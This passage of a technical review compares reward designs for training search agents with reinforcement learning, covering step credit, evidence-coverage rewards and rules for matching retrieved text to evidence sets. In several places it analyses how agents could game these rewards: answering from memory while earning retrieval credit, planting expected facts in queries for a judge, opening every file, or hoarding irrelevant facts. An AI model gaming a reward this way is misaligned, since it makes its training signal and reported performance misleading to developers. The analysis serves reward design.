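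The method seems to work, although the published comparison doesn't isolate its downside. After 200 training steps, average EM was 0.344 for Search-R1, 0.363 with the notes, 0.394 with the notes and query rules, and 0.410 with those plus the formatting penalty and F1 reward.

### Credit that cannot reverse the outcome

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, leave the reward alone and adjust the advantage of individual steps. A language model checks which of the documents cited in the answer support the hidden entities and relations in the evidence set. Each supported item is worth 0.03 to the step that first found the document, up to a total credit c of 0.10 per step. The step's advantage A then becomes

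A × (1 + c) if A is positive

A × (1 − c) if A is negative

Under an outcome reward, the four rollouts have advantages of ±0.87. If each successful search earned a credit of 0.09, the advantage would rise to +0.94 for the search behind the right answer and to −0.79 for the search behind the wrong one. The right answer from memory would stay at +0.87.

The second line of the rule matters because failed rollouts often contain useful work. Xu and colleagues found that 7.0% of the steps in incorrect rollouts found target evidence, and 83.5% of the steps in correct rollouts found none. Applying the credit only to positive advantages lowered the BrowseComp score from 20.9% to 20.1% and the scores on two other benchmarks by about two points.

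They multiply the advantage because adding a fixed credit could turn a small negative advantage positive. They also considered raising the advantage to a power, but that would strengthen advantages below 1 and weaken those above it. Huang and colleagues add their per-search credit, so it can change the sign of an outcome advantage and still works when the outcomes tie.

STAMP can't reinforce a failed search or encourage over-search in an all-correct group, where every advantage is zero and stays zero. For the same reason, the agent learns nothing from an all-wrong group. STAMP also does little to discourage answering from memory, because a correct answer from memory keeps its full advantage and a researched one gets at most 10% more on a few of its steps.

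With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, STAMP raised scores over outcome-only GRPO from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart, and from 70% to 73% on xbench-DS. In the same comparison, training with a whole-rollout reward based on the share of hidden entities found, which roughly resembles coverage, gave 15.9%, 27.7% and 65%. This somewhat supports crediting individual steps and keeping the outcome as the main signal, though entities alone are an incomplete measure of evidence.

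### Published comparisons of weights

Xu and colleagues also trained agents with different amounts of credit.

| Setting | BrowseComp (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | xbench-DS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step credit | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70 |
| 0.01 per item, cap 0.10 | 17.8 | 29.4 | 69 |
| 0.03 per item, cap 0.05 | 17.9 | 29.1 | 71 |
| 0.03 per item, cap 0.10 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73 |
| 0.03 per item, cap 0.15 | 16.3 | 27.7 | 65 |
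| 0.05 per item, cap 0.10 | 19.7 | 33.2 | 70 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a credit of 0.03 per item and a cap of 0.10 per step work best, but the pattern in their results is hard to explain. The smallest credit should behave almost like no credit, yet it did slightly worse than no credit on all three benchmarks. Raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.15 affects only steps that would earn more than 0.10, which takes at least four items at 0.03 each. They say such steps are uncommon, but the BrowseComp score fell by 4.6 points with the higher cap. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the difference between settings, including some of the gain at the chosen one.

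Huang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25 by applying five weights to saved rollouts from early training, without training agents at other weights. They counted how often the retrieval reward caused a rank reversal, where the answer with the lower F1 in a pair gets the higher total reward, or a sign reversal, where a rollout's advantage switches between positive and negative.

| Reversals (%) | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.50 | α = 1 |
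|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, coverage with dependencies | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.99 |
| Rank, answer match | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 2.45 | 3.90 |
| Sign, coverage with dependencies | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 4.62 |
| Sign, answer match | 0.42 | 0.92 | 2.49 | 4.39 | 7.29 |

Surprisingly, even at a weight of 1, coverage with dependencies reversed the order of only about 2% of the pairs, probably because better evidence usually accompanies a better answer and many rollouts found the same amount of evidence. The counts leave out pairs with equal answers, where coverage decides the order at any positive weight. They also describe agents that had not trained on the weights being compared. Over thousands of updates at a weight of 1, an agent can learn to find evidence and neglect its answers, so conflicts that were rare in the saved rollouts could become common.

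Comparisons of trained agents give some reason for caution about large weights. Jin and colleagues got worse scores as they increased their retrieval bonus, and Stoianov and colleagues measured a higher hallucination rate at a weight of 0.4 than at 0.2. But the first bonus applied only to wrong answers and the second had a cap, so neither result identifies a good weight for a plain coverage reward. A weight of 0.25 is a reasonable place to start because it keeps the reward for fully right answers above the reward for fully wrong ones and has improved answers in one set of experiments. It does not protect against over-search under standard GRPO, so a developer who cares about that also needs to change the normalisation or the rule for combining rewards.

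## How retrieved evidence is matched to the evidence set

Any coverage reward needs a rule for deciding whether a search result counts as evidence. The rule can credit text that doesn't support the answer or miss text that does. If it makes these errors, choosing the reward's weight carefully is of little use.

| Rule | Annotation needed | Typical false credit | Typical missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|
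| A result contains the reference answer | Question and answer | The words occur in an unrelated passage | The page gives the answer in other words |
| A result is an annotated passage or section | Location of each supporting passage | The agent sees only part of it, without the key fact | Another page gives the same fact |
| The results supply the reference facts | List of the facts needed | The program treats two different facts as the same | Other facts also settle the question |
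| The agent's queries resemble a teacher model's | The teacher's queries | A good query returns nothing useful | Another way of dividing up the question works as well |
| A model judges the results | Question and answer, usually with the facts needed | The judge fills a gap from its own memory | The judge overlooks indirect support |

Exact evidence matching means using one of the first two rules. Huang and colleagues applied both to the same searches. To match the answer string, their program looks for the reference answer in the title and body of each result, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. To match an annotated passage, a result must come from the right paragraph of the right Wikipedia page and include the start of a marked mention of the sub-question's answer.

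The choice of rule greatly changes the reward. On the saved rollouts, the reward averaged 0.54 under answer match and 0.21 under coverage with dependencies. Some of that gap is probably false credit, but some arises because answer match ignores the earlier links in the chain.

### Answer strings in unrelated passages

A page about the temples of the Pagan dynasty contains the answer to the Burma question, even if it never mentions Narathu. Under answer match, an agent can find this page, recall the rest from memory and earn full retrieval credit.

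String matching is less reliable for short answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the answer is "7". The author's own page may list seven publications without containing the digit, so a string test would miss the best source. The same test would wrongly credit a passage about a king who reigned from 1171 to 1174, because those years contain a 7. Matching only whole words would prevent that false match but would still miss the author's page.

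Yes-or-no questions are the extreme case. If the question is whether Naratheinkha's father belonged to the Konbaung dynasty and the answer is "no", a search for "no" also matches "known", "north" and "November". Matching whole words helps only a little, because a phrase such as "there is no record" contains the word without answering the question. When the answer is "yes", a passage that proves it will usually receive no reward, because encyclopedias rarely use the word.

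Under GRPO, this removes most of the training signal a retrieval reward could provide. When the answer is "no", almost any search earns full credit, so the reward becomes a flat bonus for searching. When the answer is "yes", almost every rollout gets zero, so the retrieval scores tie. In both cases, good queries gain no advantage over bad ones.

Wang and colleagues trained DeSA partly on HotpotQA, which includes yes-or-no questions. The published formula for their recall reward also checks for the answer string, with no exception for these questions, so DeSA's recall stage has this problem unless the accompanying code adds an exception. Huang and colleagues' training questions all begin with "What is the name of", which avoids the problem but means that their good results with answer match don't show that it would work on a mixed set of questions. A developer could leave yes-or-no questions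 out of the retrieval reward, or match retrieved text against the supporting paragraphs that HotpotQA already identifies.

### The same fact on another page

Matching annotated passages prevents most of this false credit, but it can penalise a good search. Suppose an agent finds the annotated passages about the monarch and the dynasty, then learns the father's name from a list of Burmese kings that nobody annotated. The agent has found all three facts, but q is 0.67 instead of 1. Here is how four rules score this rollout and two others, all three of which answer correctly.

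| Rollout | Answer string | Annotated passages | Annotated passages with dependencies | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all three annotated passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds two of them, and the father's name in the list of kings | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Finds only the page about temples, and answers from memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dependencies make the error larger. The program has no record that the agent found the father's name, so it also gives no credit for the dynasty passage.

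With a reward weight of 0.25, the agent that used the list earns 1.17, and the one that followed the annotator's route earns 1.25. GRPO enlarges this small difference when the answers tie. If two rollouts in a group of four follow each route and all four are correct, the annotated route gets an advantage of +0.87 and the other gets −0.87, as if its two answers were wrong. Per-search credit has a similar problem, because it treats the query that found the list as having found nothing.

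Failing to credit evidence that agents retrieve also weakens their incentive to search. The break-even weight is (m − s)/q, so if the program matches only half of the evidence that agents find, the weight has to double to deter them from giving the same answers from memory.

### Partial documents and changed pages

Search tools often return pieces of documents, and the annotated fact may not be in the piece the agent sees. Huang and colleagues divide Wikipedia into separate chunks of 100 words. In 265 of their 52,435 evidence records, no chunk contains a complete mention of the answer. Their rule requires only the start of a mention, so it can give credit for a chunk that breaks off partway through a name. They found requiring the whole mention would reduce the credit in only 20 of 7,680 rollouts. This check covers only the answer's name, not the sentence around it. For example, a chunk can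 contain "Pagan dynasty" while the king's name is in the previous chunk.

The problem is larger in BrowseComp-Plus, where the labels apply to whole documents that average about 5,200 words. In the main experiments, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of questions, none of the documents labelled as containing the answer had it in those first 512 tokens. An agent could therefore get credit for retrieving a document without seeing the relevant part. The missing text evidently mattered, because GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61% when it was given a tool for reading full documents.

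Dividing the documents into passages doesn't solve this by itself. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) notes that the document labels can't be applied directly to passages, because a relevant document can contain many irrelevant passages. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) had to locate the evidence within each document by matching numbers and clues, using a language model for difficult cases, and this extra step can introduce errors.

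Labels also become invalid when documents change. An edit can move a fact to another paragraph or remove it, and a web page can disappear. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions for which they couldn't retrieve every page cited as evidence, partly because the model that proposed the pages had invented some addresses. They then froze the collection, which keeps the labels valid but means the agent no longer searches the live web. A frozen collection can also lack the evidence some questions need, as the 2018 Wikipedia corpus did.

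### How much evidence annotators leave out

BrowseComp-Plus shows how an evidence set ends up recording one route to an answer. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen student annotators then marked the supporting text and replaced evidence that failed their checks, which took over 400 hours in total. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

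Chen and colleagues made searching harder by adding distracting pages. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and collected up to 100 Google results for each search. These pages are also the most likely to contain the same facts as the evidence documents, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some unlabelled documents may be relevant. *From Crawled to Published* leaves the distractors out of its tests because nobody can be sure that they don't help.

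Some of the labeled documents also repeat each other. According to *From Crawled to Published*, the median question has two documents that contain the answer, some questions have as many as ten, and any one of them is enough. If a question has six evidence documents, and three of them give the same answer and nothing else of use, an agent that finds one of those three and all three of the remaining documents has everything it needs. Its document coverage, however, is 4/6, or 0.67.

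In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how much equivalent evidence a large collection can contain. They adapted questions from four benchmarks to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled to train language models. They found 11,450 relevant documents for 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, or about 143 per question. They found about 54 per question for 204 questions from HotpotQA, which usually need two facts.

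Comparing 143 with 6.1 doesn't give an error rate for the original labels, because ClimbMix is about 5,500 times larger and the new count includes copies of the same page and documents that rule out other answers. The total also depends on how thoroughly people search. *CORE* (2026) uses a ClimbMix version of BrowseComp-Plus with 57 questions and about 117 labelled documents per question. Still, an annotator who lists half a dozen pages for a question like these on the open web will miss most of the usable ones.

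More labels don't make document coverage a better reward. On the 80 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 12.1% of the relevant documents but answered 85.0% correctly. It scored 75.5% for grounding the separate steps of the reasoning. Some of the correct answers came from memory, since the model got 52.5% right without searching. But a reward based on the share of relevant documents retrieved would score this agent as if it had found almost nothing. On the other three sets of questions, Sol had the lowest document recall of the three models tested and by far the highest accuracy.

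### Accepting several sources

The obvious remedy is to list several acceptable passages for each fact and give credit for any one of them:

q = (facts for which the agent retrieved at least one accepted passage) / (facts needed)

The agent that learned the father's name from the list of kings would then have q = 1, if someone had added the list. Finding a second source for the same fact would earn nothing extra. If there are several valid chains of facts, the program can score the rollout against each and use the highest score.

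Finding the alternatives takes the most work. The BrowseComp-Plus annotators spent over 400 hours on the 1,005 questions that reached them, about 24 minutes each, and produced only one set of evidence per question. The CMASS pipeline uses models for most of this work. One agent writes several queries for each fact, and the pipeline also collects documents that the tested agents retrieved. Claude models decide which facts each candidate document supports. The pipeline then adds exact copies and near copies, defined as documents that share at least 70% of their five-word sequences.

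The pipeline can still miss valid evidence. It sends a document found by a tested agent to a judge only if the document matches a phrase pattern that fits the documents already accepted for that fact, so a page that states the fact in unusual words may never reach the judge. Agents also change their queries during training, so they will keep finding pages that no earlier search returned. Developers would need to judge these new pages as training continues.

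### Matching the query instead of the result

*PROGRESS* (Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues, August 2026) compares search queries, which avoids the need to annotate passages. Before training, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model breaks each question into essential search queries. During training, the same model matches the agent's queries to these if they have the same meaning and divide the question as narrowly. The coverage reward is the F1 score of these matches, with a weight of 0.2.

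If the teacher has two queries and the agent makes three, two of which match, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and the coverage score is 0.8. Unmatched queries lower precision, so the agent can't gain by sending dozens of loosely related ones. But an agent that finds everything with a single query scores at most 0.67.

When trained on HotpotQA alone, the three-billion-parameter PROGRESS agent averaged 31.28% EM on three multi-hop sets, compared with 26.96% for Search-R1. With Natural Questions added to the training data, PROGRESS averaged 30.19% and Search-R1 28.64%. In that setting, the text PROGRESS retrieved contained the reference answer for 44.96% of questions, compared with 38.66% for Search-R1. This last measure has the usual faults of string matching, but it was the same for both agents.

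Rewarding an agent for writing the expected queries doesn't measure whether its searches succeeded. The agent can get useless results, answer from memory and still earn the full coverage reward. The teacher's queries may also be wrong. One of the paper's examples asks for the record label of whoever performed "Sanctuary", so the second query depends on the performer's name. A teacher that prepares its queries in advance has to recall the name from memory or leave it blank. Comparing queries seems more useful for teaching a small model to break up a question than for making it rely on evidence.

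### Estimating which facts help

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (September 2026) has no evidence set. Its agent, FactAgent, extracts short facts from the search results and stores them. A program groups facts that mean the same thing, using similarity scores and then checks on numbers, negation and the relation described. "Narathu was Naratheinkha's father" would count as the same fact whichever page it came from.

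The program then estimates how useful each fact is from the answers in the group. If N rollouts contain the fact and S of those are correct,

utility = (S + ε)/(N + 2ε) − share of all rollouts that are correct

The constant ε stops one lucky answer from having too much influence. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the father's name appears in four rollouts, three of which are correct. With ε set to 1 for illustration, the name's utility is 4/6 − 0.5 = +0.17. A fact that appears only in two wrong rollouts has a utility of 1/4 − 0.5 = −0.25. The agent earns credit when it adds useful facts to the store, and the search that found them gets a share of that credit.

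This removes the penalty for using an unannotated page, but it measures association with correct answers rather than support for them. A fact gets credit if rollouts that contain it happen to end in correct answers, even if the agent answered from memory. The method gives no reward to an agent that answers with an empty store. But the reward formula doesn't check the saved facts against the results, so one irrelevant or remembered fact might be enough to avoid this penalty.

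The formula also rewards some facts when every answer is wrong. A fact that appears in only one rollout gets a utility of 1/3 − 0 = +0.33, again with ε = 1. The agent can't collect extra credit for paraphrases, because each group of equivalent facts counts once, but it could still collect credit by saving many different irrelevant facts. When every answer is right, a fact that appears in only one rollout gets −0.33, which discourages further searching. A smaller ε reduces both effects.

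The seven-billion-parameter FactAgent reached an average exact match (EM) score of 51.2 over seven question sets, 3.2 points above the strongest competing method. FactAgent also replaced the usual search history with the fact store, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

### Using a model as the judge

A model judge can recognise that a list of kings supplies the father's name, even if nobody has annotated the list, and it can reject the page about temples. Its main drawback is the number of results it has to process. Huang and colleagues train on 14,000 questions with five rollouts each. At about 2.5 searches per rollout and three passages per search, one pass through the questions produces about 525,000 passages. A string test needs almost no compute by comparison. Developers can reduce the judge's workload by saving earlier judgments and sending it only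 the results that fail an exact match.

A judge model trained on text that names Naratheinkha's father may accept a passage that never names him. Requiring a quotation for each fact makes this less likely, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the search result. The CMASS pipeline also has an agent read quotations in context, because a quotation can contain the expected words but refer to a different person or date.

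If the judge can see the agent's queries and reasoning, the agent may learn during training to write the expected facts there and get credit for finding them. The judge should therefore see only what the search tool returned. Huang and colleagues apply the same restriction to their string test. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since the BrowseComp-Plus annotators agreed with one another only a little over 80% of the time.

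### Closed collections and the open web

Exact matching is safest for a small collection that one organisation controls. A person can read all twelve files in T-Tech's knowledge base and mark every section that states a given rule. When the company changes a rule, it can update the labels too. Private records also suit exact matching, because nobody else publishes copies of them. In such a small collection, an agent could most easily exploit the reward by opening every file, which would give q = 1 on every question that needs the knowledge base. A limit on lookups or a penalty for reading irrelevant sections would prevent this.

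Matching evidence is harder in a fixed copy of Wikipedia because the same fact can appear on several pages, though the text doesn't change. Huang and colleagues' results show that exact matching can still teach an agent to search better there. They found that the coverage-trained agent retrieved no evidence for 46% of the test questions, but this figure is probably too high, because an agent that found a fact only on an unannotated page would count as having found nothing.

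Exact matching is least reliable on the open web, where pages change and popular facts have many sources. A low q there may mean only that the agent found different pages from the annotator. A developer could still use an exact match to confirm success quickly, but should have a judge check the other results before treating a search as a failure.
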